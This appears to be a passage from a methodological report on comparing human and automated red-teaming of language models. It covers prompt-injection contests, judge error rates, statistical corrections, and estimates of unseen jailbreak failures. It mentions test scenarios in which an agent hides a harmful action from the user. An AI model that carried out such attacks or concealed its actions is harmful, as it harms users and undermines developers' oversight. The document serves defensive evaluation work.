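None of these collections contains attacks by known criminals. Entrants have a different purpose, and their working conditions are better than a criminal's in some ways but not in others.

A competition entrant can fail thousands of times without losing an account, and the organisers supply both the goal and a safe copy of the target. Criminals usually have to find out for themselves what an agent can do, and their failures may alert the company. But they can choose the easiest target and goal, spend months on them and combine a prompt injection with ordinary hacking. Someone who finds a valuable attack may also sell it or keep it secret instead of revealing it for a prize.

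Contest entrants may resemble criminals more in skill than in motive. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the best performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that a student without a technical background could become competent fairly quickly. However, attacking agents now takes more technical expertise than attacking chatbots did, and Fredrikson says that fewer people are able and willing to do it. The company's October 2026 competition offers $300,000, far more than earlier ones, which may attract a different group of people. Developers who combine records from several years should not assume that the attackers stayed the same.

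Contest records are best treated as evidence about skilled, motivated volunteers with generous access. A company could check how well this evidence applies to criminals by comparing the tactics in contest records with those used by accounts it has banned for serious misuse. If the banned accounts used tactics that no entrant tried, the contest would be a poor reference for attackers of that kind, however many people took part.

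### Private and dangerous material

The details that make a transcript useful can also make it unsafe to publish. A record that links one person's attempts over several weeks may identify that person, especially if it includes exact times and comments. Logs of ordinary use are riskier, because people tell chatbots about their health, work and families. A company can reduce the risk by replacing names with random codes, recording the minutes between attempts instead of the clock time, and grouping people's experience into broad categories. But it cannot easily remove personal details from the conversations without changing some of the attacks.

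Successful transcripts may also contain working attacks and dangerous answers. Li and colleagues removed the model's replies for this reason, so nobody outside Scale AI can check from the release whether the attacks succeeded. They also removed some subjects, including some where a missed attack would do the most harm.

Dziemian and colleagues were even more cautious. They published 95 attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL but failed on every closed model. This sensibly avoids helping criminals, but it makes the public set a misleading test. If the developer of one of those closed models replayed the 95 attacks, they could expect almost none to work. By contrast, the 44 attacks in the private set that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models.

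Besides sharing attacks with the laboratories, the organisers gave the full data to UK AISI and CAISI. Zou and colleagues also keep their selected attacks private, partly so that developers can't train on them and then do well on the test. A few institutions can therefore use good records, but everyone else has to trust their results. One compromise would be to publish the number of attempts, time, tactic and outcome for each anonymous attacker and scenario, without any of the text. Outsiders could then at least calculate every success rate themselves.

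### Judging people and programs alike

Comparing human and automated attacks requires the same judge and definition of success for both. Most scenarios in the late 2025 competition had two checks, in which a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model scored whether the agent's reply hid this from the user. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 16% of attempts produced the harmful action, but only about half of those also passed the second check. On Claude Opus 4.5, only about a quarter of the attempts that produced the action passed the second check. A developer who counted every harmful action caused by an automated attack as a success would be using a much easier standard than the human attackers had to meet.

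The model's verdicts are also less certain than the program's. The model scored each reply from 0 to 10, and Dziemian and colleagues set the pass mark at 7 based on their experience with earlier competitions, without tuning it on this one.

#### How often judges are wrong

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judge models with human labels. The 6,642 labelled replies came from five automated attacks on four open models. The judges were on average only slightly more accurate than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. Their accuracy varied with the attack, the target model and the subject. One of the attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, and much of its apparent success came from replies that the judge wrongly marked as harmful.

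The result applies to difficult cases, because people labelled only replies that another judge had already marked as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. The paper reports that people rated 1,437 replies harmful and 5,205 harmless, but its percentages are the other way round. If the counts are right, more than three-quarters of the other judge's harmful labels were wrong. The study contains no human attacks, so it can't show whether judges do better or worse on those.

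*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that a judge's resistance to manipulation depends heavily on which model it uses and how its instructions are worded. A developer should therefore keep both fixed, and rejudge the old human transcripts whenever either changes. Rejudging requires the target's saved replies.

There is less evidence about human conversations. The main figure is still that GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of the jailbreaks that Scale AI's reviewers had approved in 2024. It may have missed some of these because it judged each reply separately, and a harmful answer can be spread over several replies.

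Reviewers checked 100 of the roughly 3,900 replies to automated attacks that GPT-4o had marked harmless, and found no successful attacks among them. A sample of 100 is too small to rule out the possibility that GPT-4o missed more than a hundred successes in the full set.

It also often counted partial or irrelevant answers as successes. A human reviewer was supposed to remove these, but the automated success rates that Li and colleagues published correspond to a total of 464 successes, exactly the number that GPT-4o flagged. The published rates may therefore still include false successes, in which case the red teamers' lead was larger than it appeared.

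Judges can also disagree widely about conversations, as Zhang and colleagues found with Foot-in-the-Door. Without human labels, researchers can't tell from this disagreement which judge's success rate is closer to the truth.

#### Correcting the success rate

If the judge makes different mistakes on human and automated attacks, a developer can correct for this by having people label a sample of each. The sample gives the judge's sensitivity, the share of real successes that it recognises (T in the earlier formula for the reported rate), and its specificity, the share of real failures that it recognises (1 − F). Solving that formula for the true rate gives:

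true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language model judges.

Suppose a judge has a specificity of 95% on both kinds of attack, but detects 90% of successful automated attacks and only 60% of successful human ones.

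| | Automated attacks | Human attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 10% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% |
| Calculation | 0.05 / 0.85 | 0.25 / 0.55 |
| Corrected rate | 5.9% | 45% |

The gap nearly doubles, from 20 percentage points to almost 40. About half of the observed automated successes are false, because failures are so common that even a 5% error rate counts many of them as successes. For human attacks, missed successes matter more than false ones.

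A developer who had tested the judge only on automated attacks might use a sensitivity of 90% for both automated and human attacks. The corrected human rate would then be 29%, and most of the gap would stay hidden. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing the same error rates for different target models assumes that the judge behaves the same on all of them. Reusing them for different attackers requires the same assumption.

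The example's sensitivity of 60% is deliberately pessimistic. At 88%, the lowest acceptance rate Li and colleagues measured for GPT-4o, the corrected human rate would be 30%, almost the same as the observed rate. But their figure comes from one judge and one group of red teamers in 2024, so a developer would need to measure sensitivity again for new targets and attacks.

The accuracy of the correction also depends on the size of the labelled sample. If the 60% came from 30 detections in 50 real human successes, the judge's true sensitivity could plausibly lie between about 45% and 74%. The corrected human rate would then range from about 36% to 63%. A few hundred more labelled successes would narrow this range considerably, but more unlabelled attacks would not.

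If the judge is barely better than guessing, the denominator is close to zero, and a tiny change in the observed rate can change the corrected rate a lot. With a sensitivity and specificity of 55% each, every extra point in the observed rate adds ten points to the corrected one. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes a judge that does better than random guessing. For attacks like those in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people would have to check the results themselves.

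The judge's error rates must also use the same unit as the success rate, such as attempts or scenarios. If the judge's mistakes are independent, a specificity of 95% per attempt falls to about 36% for a scenario with 20 attempts, because one false success is enough to mark the whole scenario as broken. A developer who counts scenarios can avoid most of these errors by having a person confirm at least one success in each scenario that the judge marks as broken. People should also check a sample of the scenarios marked unbroken, particularly those with long human conversations, because confirming reported successes doesn't reveal the ones the judge missed.

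## Correcting an automated estimate with a sample of human tests

Correcting for the judge's errors makes human and automated success rates comparable, but a developer can rarely have people attack every scenario that a program has attacked. People can attack a random sample of those scenarios instead. The developer then measures how much lower the program's success rate is than people's on the sample, and adds that difference to the program's success rate across all scenarios.

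### A matched design

The adjustment makes sense only if people and the program face the same task. A developer could arrange this in six steps:

1. Define the reference attackers and how to count their success. For example, three experienced red teamers might each spend up to 30 minutes on a scenario, working alone, and the scenario counts as broken if any of them succeeds.
2. List the scenarios that matter and draw from them at random. In the example below, the program attacks 500 scenarios and people attack a random 50 of those.
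3. Freeze the target, so that both sides attack the same version of the model, with the same instructions, filters and settings, and see the same things in return.
4. Set both budgets before anyone attacks.
5. Choose the judge and the definition of success in advance, and don't tell the judge who wrote each attack.
6. Assign people to scenarios at random, and keep each side's attacks hidden from the other.

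Because a program's success rate depends on when it stops, a developer could easily make the mistake of running it until it matched the human testers, and then find nothing to correct. The fourth step prevents this. The two budgets can differ, because the correction measures the program's shortfall at its own budget.

The program and the human testers don't strictly need equal access either. A program that receives token probabilities can still help predict the success of people who don't, as long as it receives them in all 500 scenarios. But when access differs, the gap between their success rates is hard to interpret, and there is less reason to expect the same gap in the next test.

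If three people each spend up to half an hour on every scenario, testing 50 scenarios takes at most 75 hours of work, and testing all 500 would take at most 750.

### The difference estimator

Suppose the program breaks 20% of the 500 scenarios. In the 50 that people also attacked, the results are:

| | Program succeeded | Program failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People succeeded | 10 | 13 | 23 |
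| People failed | 1 | 26 | 27 |
| Total | 11 | 39 | 50 |

People broke 46% of the sample and the program broke 22%, a shortfall of 24 percentage points. The difference estimator adds this to the program's overall rate:

estimated human rate = 20% + (46% − 22%) = 44%

The corrected estimate is slightly lower than the 46% that people achieved because the program did a little better in the sample than overall. This suggests that the 50 scenarios were slightly easier than average.

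To find the margin of error, count each success as 1 and each failure as 0, and subtract the program's result from the people's in each sampled scenario. The difference is +1 in 13 scenarios, −1 in one and 0 in the other 36. These differences have a variance of 14/50 − 0.24², or 0.2224, and the program's 500 results have a variance of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. The 95% interval is:

44% ± 1.96 × √(0.2224/50 + 0.16/500) = 44% ± 13.5 points

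The human success rate therefore probably lies between about 30% and 58%. (The formula assumes that the 50 scenarios are separate from the 500. Here they are among them, but this changes the margin by less than a point.)

#### Why the program hardly helped

If the developer had used only the human results, the estimate would have been 46% ± 13.8 points. The 500 automated tests narrowed the margin by 0.3 points, about as much as having people attack two more scenarios.

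The program helped so little because its result in a scenario was a poor guide to the people's result. It failed in 13 of the 23 scenarios that they broke. More automated tests would not fix this, since running the program on 5,000 scenarios would only reduce the margin to 13.1 points.

A program that agreed with people more often would help much more. Suppose it broke 40% of the 500 scenarios and 21 of the 50 that people attacked, including 20 that people also broke. The corrected estimate would still be 44%, but the margin would shrink to 8.9 points. People would have to attack about 120 scenarios to get that margin without the program.

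The original program's estimate of 20% lies well outside the interval, so even this small human sample shows that the program badly underestimated the reference attackers.

#### What the interval leaves out

The interval accounts for chance in which scenarios were sampled, but not in who attacked them. If the same three red teamers attack all 50 scenarios, the result describes those three, and individuals can differ a lot, as they did in the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran. Drawing each scenario's attackers at random from a larger pool would make the result less dependent on a few individuals, though the developer would then have to include the differences between attackers in the margin of error.

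The formula is also unreliable when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. If people broke none of the 50 scenarios, it would give the human sample alone a margin of zero, even though a true success rate of 5.8% would produce that result about one time in 20.

It also matters that the 50 scenarios are a random sample. If people test only the scenarios that the program could not break, their success rate applies only to those scenarios. In the example, these make up four-fifths of all scenarios, and people broke 13 of the 39 in the sample, or 33%. Adding that 33% to the program's 20% would therefore give too high a total, 53%. A developer can include a larger share of the scenarios where a successful attack would do the most harm, but must then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

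### Prediction-powered inference

Scientists often have a similar problem. Satellite images can roughly predict forest loss for every parcel of land in the Amazon, but reliable measurements come largely from expensive field visits. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) uses the reliable measurements to correct the predictions. For a simple average, this method is the difference estimator, which survey statisticians already used. The paper extends it to other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients.

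They tested the method on data for which they knew the right answer. To show that some deforestation had occurred, they needed 21 reliable measurements with the predictions and 35 without them. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 images labelled by people instead of 449. In every application, treating the predictions as correct gave an interval that missed the true value.

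In red teaming, the human results are the reliable measurements and the program's results are the predictions. The program in the example was so little help because an attack program is built to break its target, whereas the models that Angelopoulos and colleagues used were built to predict the quantity in question, or something close to it.

A developer could therefore train a separate model to predict whether people will break a scenario. Its inputs could be the scenario type, the number of queries the program needed and the highest score of any failed attack. The training data would have to come from earlier human tests. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same observations to train the predictor and correct it makes the interval too narrow.

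#### Giving the program less weight

When the predictions are poor, the difference estimator can have a wider margin than the human sample alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid this by giving the predictions a weight, λ:

estimated human rate = human rate in sample + λ × (program's overall rate − program's rate in sample)

The formula ignores the program when λ = 0 and becomes the difference estimator when λ = 1. The best weight depends on how strongly the program's results correlate with the human testers' results. In the example, it is about 0.56, which gives an estimate of 45% ± 12 points. The program now adds as much precision as about 13 extra human-tested scenarios would, instead of two.

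When each result is simply success or failure, a more intuitive calculation gives almost the same answer. People broke 10 of the 11 scenarios that the program broke (91%) and 13 of the 39 that it didn't (33%). Since the program broke 20% of all 500 scenarios, people should break about 45% of them (0.2 × 91% + 0.8 × 33%).

Before starting, a developer should decide how many human tests to run. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for this and warns that treating predictions as real measurements makes the required sample seem smaller than it is. If the program's results were no help, the three-person panel would need to attack about 380 scenarios, taking up to 570 hours, to get a margin of five points around 46%.

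### How success grows with the budget

The corrected 44% applies to people with half an hour each. To find the figure for ten minutes or three hours, a developer needs a budget curve, which plots the share of scenarios broken against time or number of attempts.

A similar curve for the program can show whether more queries would make up the shortfall. If the program reached 44% after 5,000 queries per scenario, the developer could use that many in later tests of the same target. If its curve levelled off at 25%, no practical number of queries would be enough. Even if the overall rates match, the program and the people may break different scenarios.

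#### A curve with three points

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark in which strong prompt injections succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% with ten attempts, which is fairly close to the measured rate, and 99% with 100, which is far too high.

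Two simple models fit all three figures to within half a percentage point, assuming that they are shares of scenarios:

| | Model with unbreakable scenarios | Model with very hard scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Easier scenarios | 63%, each with a 7.5% chance per attempt | 60%, each with a 7.8% chance per attempt |
| Other scenarios | 37%, with no chance | 40%, each with a 0.08% chance per attempt |
| Predicted success within 1,000 attempts | 63% | 82% |

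We can't tell from the published figures which is right, yet the predictions for 1,000 attempts differ by 19 points. Feng and colleagues' more accurate forecasts used the results for each request, which contain much more information than three averages.

#### Time to first break

For human attackers, the most useful record is often the time until someone first breaks a scenario. If people attack a scenario for 30 minutes without success, statisticians call the observation censored, meaning we know only that breaking the scenario takes longer than 30 minutes.

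Suppose people attack ten scenarios for up to 30 minutes each. They break three, after 5, 10 and 20 minutes. They give up on two others after 8 minutes and one after 15. They spend the full 30 minutes on each of the remaining four without success.

The average time to a break is about 12 minutes, but this describes only the three successes. Counting the abandoned scenarios as full failures gives a success rate of 30%, and leaving them out gives 3/7, or 43%. The Kaplan–Meier method, common in medical trials, uses each scenario for as long as people were attacking it:

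- At 5 minutes, people break one of ten scenarios, so 90% remain unbroken.
- At 10 minutes, they break one of the seven they are still attacking, which leaves 90% × 6/7, or 77%.
- At 20 minutes, they break one of the remaining five, which leaves 77% × 4/5, or 62%.

The estimated success rate within 30 minutes is therefore 38%. Because this is below 50%, the median time to a successful attack across all scenarios is over 30 minutes, even though the attacks that succeeded took 12 minutes on average.

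This method assumes that the abandoned scenarios were no harder to break than the ones people kept attacking. If people gave up because an attack seemed hopeless, as they often do, 38% is too high. Paying testers to use the full time would remove most of the problem.

### Forecasting failures too rare for the test

If an automated test produces no successes, there is no budget curve to extend. But a prompt that failed in the test might still work if repeated, since the model might refuse it 999,999 times and comply once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a prompt succeeds its elicitation probability. For a specific harmful sentence, they can calculate this from the model's token probabilities without waiting for the model to write it.

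Much of the risk often comes from the few prompts most likely to succeed. Jones and colleagues look at the success probability that one prompt in 100 reaches, then one in 1,000, and so on. They find that the logarithm of this probability tends to move towards zero by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. They fit this trend to the ten most successful prompts in a small test and extend it to a larger number of prompts.

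For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of success, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold step, it will be about 2.7 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The best of 100,000 prompts would then succeed about once in 60 tries, although a test of 1,000 prompts would probably have produced no successes.

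#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For four Claude models, they used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% for forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the result for 90,000. The average error across all settings was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very poor. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts, instead of just the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

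Most of these experiments measured the chance of one particular sentence, though a model can give the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled hundreds of replies per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a revealing keyword. Their forecasts of whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time were right in about three-quarters of cases. Checking for a keyword comes closer to measuring what a developer wants to know, but it requires far more sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a method for estimating each prompt's probability of success, and these estimates could be used as inputs for such forecasts.

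#### Stronger attackers or more attempts

Jones and colleagues also used their forecasts to choose between two automated attackers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their comparison, Sonnet usually cost 10 to 100 times as much per prompt as Haiku. In one case, Sonnet's best prompt was better than Haiku's when both generated the same number of prompts, and it improved faster as that number grew, but Haiku still produced a better one when it generated ten times as many prompts as Sonnet.

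The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the one that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. They therefore help modestly in deciding how to spend an automated testing budget, mostly when the choice matters a lot.

A more capable attacker may also be more persistent. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red did better than GPT-5.5 with the same number of queries and also tended to make more of them. A developer comparing attackers should therefore plot each one's success rate against the number of queries, because a single success rate combines the attacker's skill with its persistence.

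#### Where the forecasts stop working

Jones and colleagues never forecast more than about a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, because checking larger forecasts would have cost too much. They expect the method to work beyond that range, but a deployed model may receive billions of queries, and a small error in the trend grows the further the trend is extended.

The more important limit is that the small test and the larger one drew their prompts from the same source. The forecasts therefore predict what the same program would find with more prompts, not what people would find by using a tactic the program never uses or by changing their approach after reading the model's replies. The method can correct a test that stops too early, but a developer still needs human results to correct one that misses attacks that people would find.

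### Applying a correction to another model

Having paid for 50 human tests on one model, a developer would like to use the correction on the next. Suppose the program breaks 20% of scenarios on model A, as before, and 2% on model B. There are at least three ways to carry the correction over:

| Method | Estimated human rate on model A | Estimated human rate on model B |
|---|---|---|
| Add 24 points | 44% | 26% |
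| Multiply by 46/22 | 42% | 4% |
| Assume people break 91% of what the program breaks and 33% of the rest | 45% | 34% |

The methods produce nearly the same estimate for model A, where the developer measured the human success rate, but completely different estimates for model B. The results for model A don't show which method to use. The developer needs human results on model B, or at least on several earlier models, to see which relationship holds across models.

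#### After training against the same attacker

The problem is worst when the developer has trained model B to resist the program. The training might block the program's attacks but not the human ones, so that people still break 46% of the sampled scenarios. It might instead make the model resist all attackers in the scenarios that the program broke, in which case people would break only the other 13, or 26%. Or the model might learn to resist attacks in general, so that nobody breaks any scenario. The program's success rate is zero in all three cases, so the developer can't use it to tell them apart.

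Developers have trained many defences on known attacks. RPO, for example, adds a prompt optimised against existing attacks. When Nasr and colleagues tested it, attackers trained by reinforcement learning still succeeded in 98% of tests, and a gradient attack succeeded in 96%. The researchers tested 12 defences in all and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12.

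For example, the ratio of human to automated success that Wallace and colleagues measured on GPT-5.1 cannot be used to estimate how often people succeed against GPT-5.6. They report that OpenAI has trained every production model since GPT-5.2 on attacks from GPT-Red or its precursors, and GPT-5.1 was the last model before this began. Multiplying GPT-Red's success rate of under 4% on GPT-5.6 by the GPT-5.1 ratio of 13/84 would therefore give an unreliable estimate of less than 0.7% for people. The ratio also probably mixes units, with one rate counting submissions and the other counting scenarios.

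The whole product may also be safer than the automated result suggests. Wallace and colleagues note that their test of GPT-5.6 left out OpenAI's system-level protections, which real attackers would have to get past. A correction measured without those protections would not account for their effect.

Updating the automated attacker also makes the old correction unreliable. If an improved program breaks 40% of scenarios on model A, adding the earlier 24 points gives an estimate of 64%, although the human testers haven't changed.

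A developer should repeat the human sample whenever the model or the automated attacker changes substantially, and should test with at least one attack program whose attacks the model has not trained on. Small samples can detect only large changes in the shortfall. With 50 scenarios, each measured shortfall has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the difference between two has a margin of about 18.

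### What developers publish

No published study appears to carry out the full procedure. The GPT-Red comparison and the competition run by Nasr and colleagues come closest, but neither fixed the human budget for each scenario or used the human results to correct an automated estimate.

Recent system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a model, report both human and automated testing. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, the company describes testing the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and running new tests with its latest automated attackers. In a separate overview, OpenAI reports that Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from ordinary use and human red teaming. This compares two models on human requests, so it can't show how well the automated attackers' results predict what people would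 achieve against Astra.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's published results for Claude Opus 5. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and the success rate within 15 attempts on a broader Gray Swan test was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample, zero successes would still be compatible with a true rate of about 2%. More importantly, that range applies only to the attackers in the test. Having skilled people attack the same scenarios would show whether it also holds for them.

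Other developers have published less about repeated attempts. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 did not show how success changed with the number of attempts, and Google's card for Gemini 3 reported improvements over earlier models but not the success rates. Without these figures, outsiders can't draw a budget curve.

Cost doesn't seem to be the main obstacle for the largest companies. VentureBeat reports that more than 400 external testers spent over 5,000 hours attacking GPT-5, which would be enough time for the three-person panel to attack more than 3,000 scenarios. A company could also publish the results without revealing any attacks. Outsiders could recalculate the corrected estimate from the four counts in the human sample and the program's overall success rate, and use the two budgets to see what the estimate applies to.

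## Finding which human attacks a suite misses, and adding them

In the matched sample of 50 scenarios, people broke 23 and the program broke 10 of those. A developer can use these counts to correct the program's success rate, but improving the program requires knowing what people did in the other 13 scenarios. They may have used a tactic that the program never tries, or the program may have tried the same tactic and done it badly.

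### Coverage of tactics and of failures

Coverage is the share of human-found failures or tactics that an automated suite also finds. In the matched sample, the program found 10 of the 23 failures that humans found, so its coverage of failures is 43%. To measure its coverage of tactics, someone has to label each attempt in the human transcripts with the tactics it uses, then label the program's attempts the same way.

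A program that uses every tactic in the human transcripts can still miss most of the failures that people found in conversation if it handles conversations clumsily. In that case, its developer should improve the attacks it already makes. If the program uses few of the tactics, the developer should add new attacks.

Both figures depend on the coding scheme. Suppose people's successful attacks can be sorted into four broad classes, 20 tactics or 200 wordings, and a suite contains three of the classes, eight of the tactics and two of the wordings. Its coverage is 75% by class, 40% by tactic and 1% by wording.

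Real schemes differ even more. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a system that collects tactics from chat logs. Its developers read about 200 prompts and listed 35 tactics. They then had GPT-4 label almost 17,000 prompts with these tactics and any others it found, and grouped those with similar definitions into 5,688 clusters. If each of the 35 tactics matched a different cluster, a suite that used them all would cover 100% of the original list but 0.6% of the clusters.

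Very broad categories have the opposite problem. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores coverage as the number of threat categories, out of six, in which an attacker finds something. Six successful attacks are enough for a perfect score. (It also counts unique vulnerabilities, which is harder to satisfy.)

Deciding what counts as one failure is no easier. *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (2013) describes a Firefox security flaw that has one entry in Mozilla's security advisories but three in Mozilla's bug tracker and three in the US national database.

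*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests three ways to decide whether a failure is new. A developer can check it against a fixed list of categories, measure how similar it is to earlier failures, or ask whether the existing fixes would have prevented it. The third is the most useful for someone who has to repair the model, because it counts two attacks as one failure if a single fix stops both. But the developer may not know whether a fix stops both attacks until the fix exists.

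The developer should settle the coding scheme before calculating the suite's coverage, since it is easy to merge categories until the result looks good. Coders should label human and automated attempts together, without knowing which are which. If two people code the same sample, readers can see how often they agree.

A developer can also weight coverage by each tactic's share of people's successful attacks. If the suite includes eight of the 20 tactics, and those eight account for 80% of people's successes, its weighted coverage is 80% rather than 40%. The weighted figure is a better guide to typical attacks, but the unweighted one gives more prominence to rare tactics, which may be the only ones that work in the most dangerous scenarios.

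### Estimating how many failures nobody has found

Coverage concerns only the failures that people found. To estimate how many failures both people and the suite missed, a developer can use capture-recapture, a method from ecology. Suppose ecologists catch 60 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. They later catch 40 fish, including 24 of the 60 marked ones, or 40% of them. If marked and unmarked fish are equally easy to catch, the second catch probably includes about 40% of all the fish in the lake, which makes the total about 100.

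In the same way, suppose people find 60 failures, the suite finds 40, and 24 of these are the same. The suite's coverage is 24/60, or 40%. If it finds failures that people missed as readily as those they found, its 40 failures are 40% of the total:

estimated total = 60 × 40 / 24 = 100

People and the suite have found 60 + 40 − 24 = 76 different failures between them, which leaves an estimated 24 that nobody has seen. (It is a coincidence that this equals the overlap.)

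| | Suite found | Suite missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People found | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| People missed | 16 | 24 (estimated) | 40 (estimated) |
| Total | 40 | 60 (estimated) | 100 (estimated) |

With numbers this small, chance alone gives the total a 95% margin of error of about 18 failures either way.

#### When both sides find the easy failures

A bigger problem is that some failures are easier to find than others, for people and programs alike. Suppose there are really 160 failures, of which 40 are easy and 120 are hard:

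| | Easy failures | Hard failures | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| People find | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Suite finds | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Both find | 21 | 3 | 24 |
| Capture-recapture estimate | 40 | 120 | 100 |

The totals for people, the suite and the overlap are the same as before, so the estimate is still 100. But 84 failures remain unseen instead of 24. Most of the overlap consists of easy failures that both people and the suite were likely to find, and a large overlap lowers the formula's estimate of how many failures remain.

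The formula gives the right answer for each group separately, because within each group the suite is as likely to find a failure that people missed as one they found. A developer cannot sort unseen failures by difficulty, but can make separate estimates for different subjects or types of agent, which helps if these differ in difficulty. However, smaller groups make the estimates less stable. If people and the suite had found two of the same hard failures instead of three, the estimate for that group would be 180, and with four it would be 90.

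The estimated total can also be too high. If people mostly find weaknesses in long conversations and the suite mostly finds weaknesses to single messages, the two will share few failures even if together they have found nearly all of them. False successes also raise the estimate, because they usually appear in only one of the two sets. If ten of the suite's 40 failures were judging errors outside the overlap, removing them would lower the estimated total from 100 to 75.

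Copying human attacks into the suite creates overlap that is unrelated to how many failures exist, so the estimate should use people whose attacks were not used to build the suite. Recording each finder separately also helps, because statisticians can then compare several groups and look for signs that they tend to find the same failures. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026), which deals with AI agents that nominate items for review, recommends logging who found each item and reporting the share found as an interval.

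No published study appears to have used capture-recapture to compare human and automated attacks on language models. Capture-recapture estimates can be too high or too low, so they are most useful as a warning. Because the method usually undercounts, a high estimate of unseen failures means it is too early to stop testing.

### The chance that the next success is new

A large number of unseen failures may matter little if each is extremely rare. To account for this, the Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next successful attack will be of a kind nobody has seen. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of successful attacks.

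Suppose people found their 60 failures through 200 successful attacks, and 22 of the failures turned up only once. The estimate is 22/200, or 11%, because 22 of the 200 successful attacks exposed a failure that none of the other 199 did.

Statisticians have used such rare sightings to study animals and vocabulary. According to *The Statistical Compass* (2026), Efron and Thisted treated the words in Shakespeare's known works as species and concluded that he probably knew at least 35,000 words that don't appear in those works.

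#### Good-Turing in software testing

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to fuzzing. In one example, Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a program that reads images. He treated each path through the program's code as a species and each generated input as an animal of one species.

After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 routes had appeared exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would reveal a new route was therefore about seven in a million, or one new route every minute and a half. AFL's display showed that almost 18 minutes had passed since the last discovery, which might have persuaded a tester to stop. Twelve hours later, the display showed a gap of only 31 seconds, although the estimated wait had risen to 15 minutes. The time since the last discovery depends heavily on luck, whereas the Good-Turing estimate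 uses data from the whole run.

Böhme also used a formula called Chao1 to estimate the total number of kinds:

estimated total = kinds found + (kinds seen once)² / (2 × kinds seen twice)

If 11 of the 60 failures turned up twice, the Chao1 estimate is 60 + 22²/22, or 82. Chao1 is normally a lower limit, so this is consistent with the capture-recapture estimate of 100.

The estimate was less reliable early in Böhme's example. After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 routes, with 447 seen once and 70 seen twice, which gives an estimated total of about 6,370. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 routes and the estimate had fallen to 5,408. One possible reason is that AFL is adaptive: it builds new inputs from those that revealed something, so its inputs are not a random sample. Human attackers also build on earlier attempts that revealed something, so a developer should expect similar errors.

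#### Why a program's own record is not enough

Böhme's estimates apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. A program that attacks a language model by repeatedly rewording one role-play will soon stop finding new kinds of success, so its Good-Turing estimate of the chance of finding another will approach zero, even though people may know dozens of tactics it never uses.

To learn about human attacks, a developer has to apply the estimate to human transcripts. The developer should count each person only once for each kind of success. Otherwise, if one person discovers a new attack and repeats it 50 times, it will no longer count as a kind seen once, and the estimate will be too low.

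The Good-Turing estimate also depends on the coding scheme. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applied Good-Turing to items such as the entries in scoring rubrics, grouping them by the words they shared. Under its finer grouping, nearly every item was its own kind, and the estimated chance that the next item would be a new kind stayed close to 100%. Coding attacks by their exact wording would probably have the same effect.

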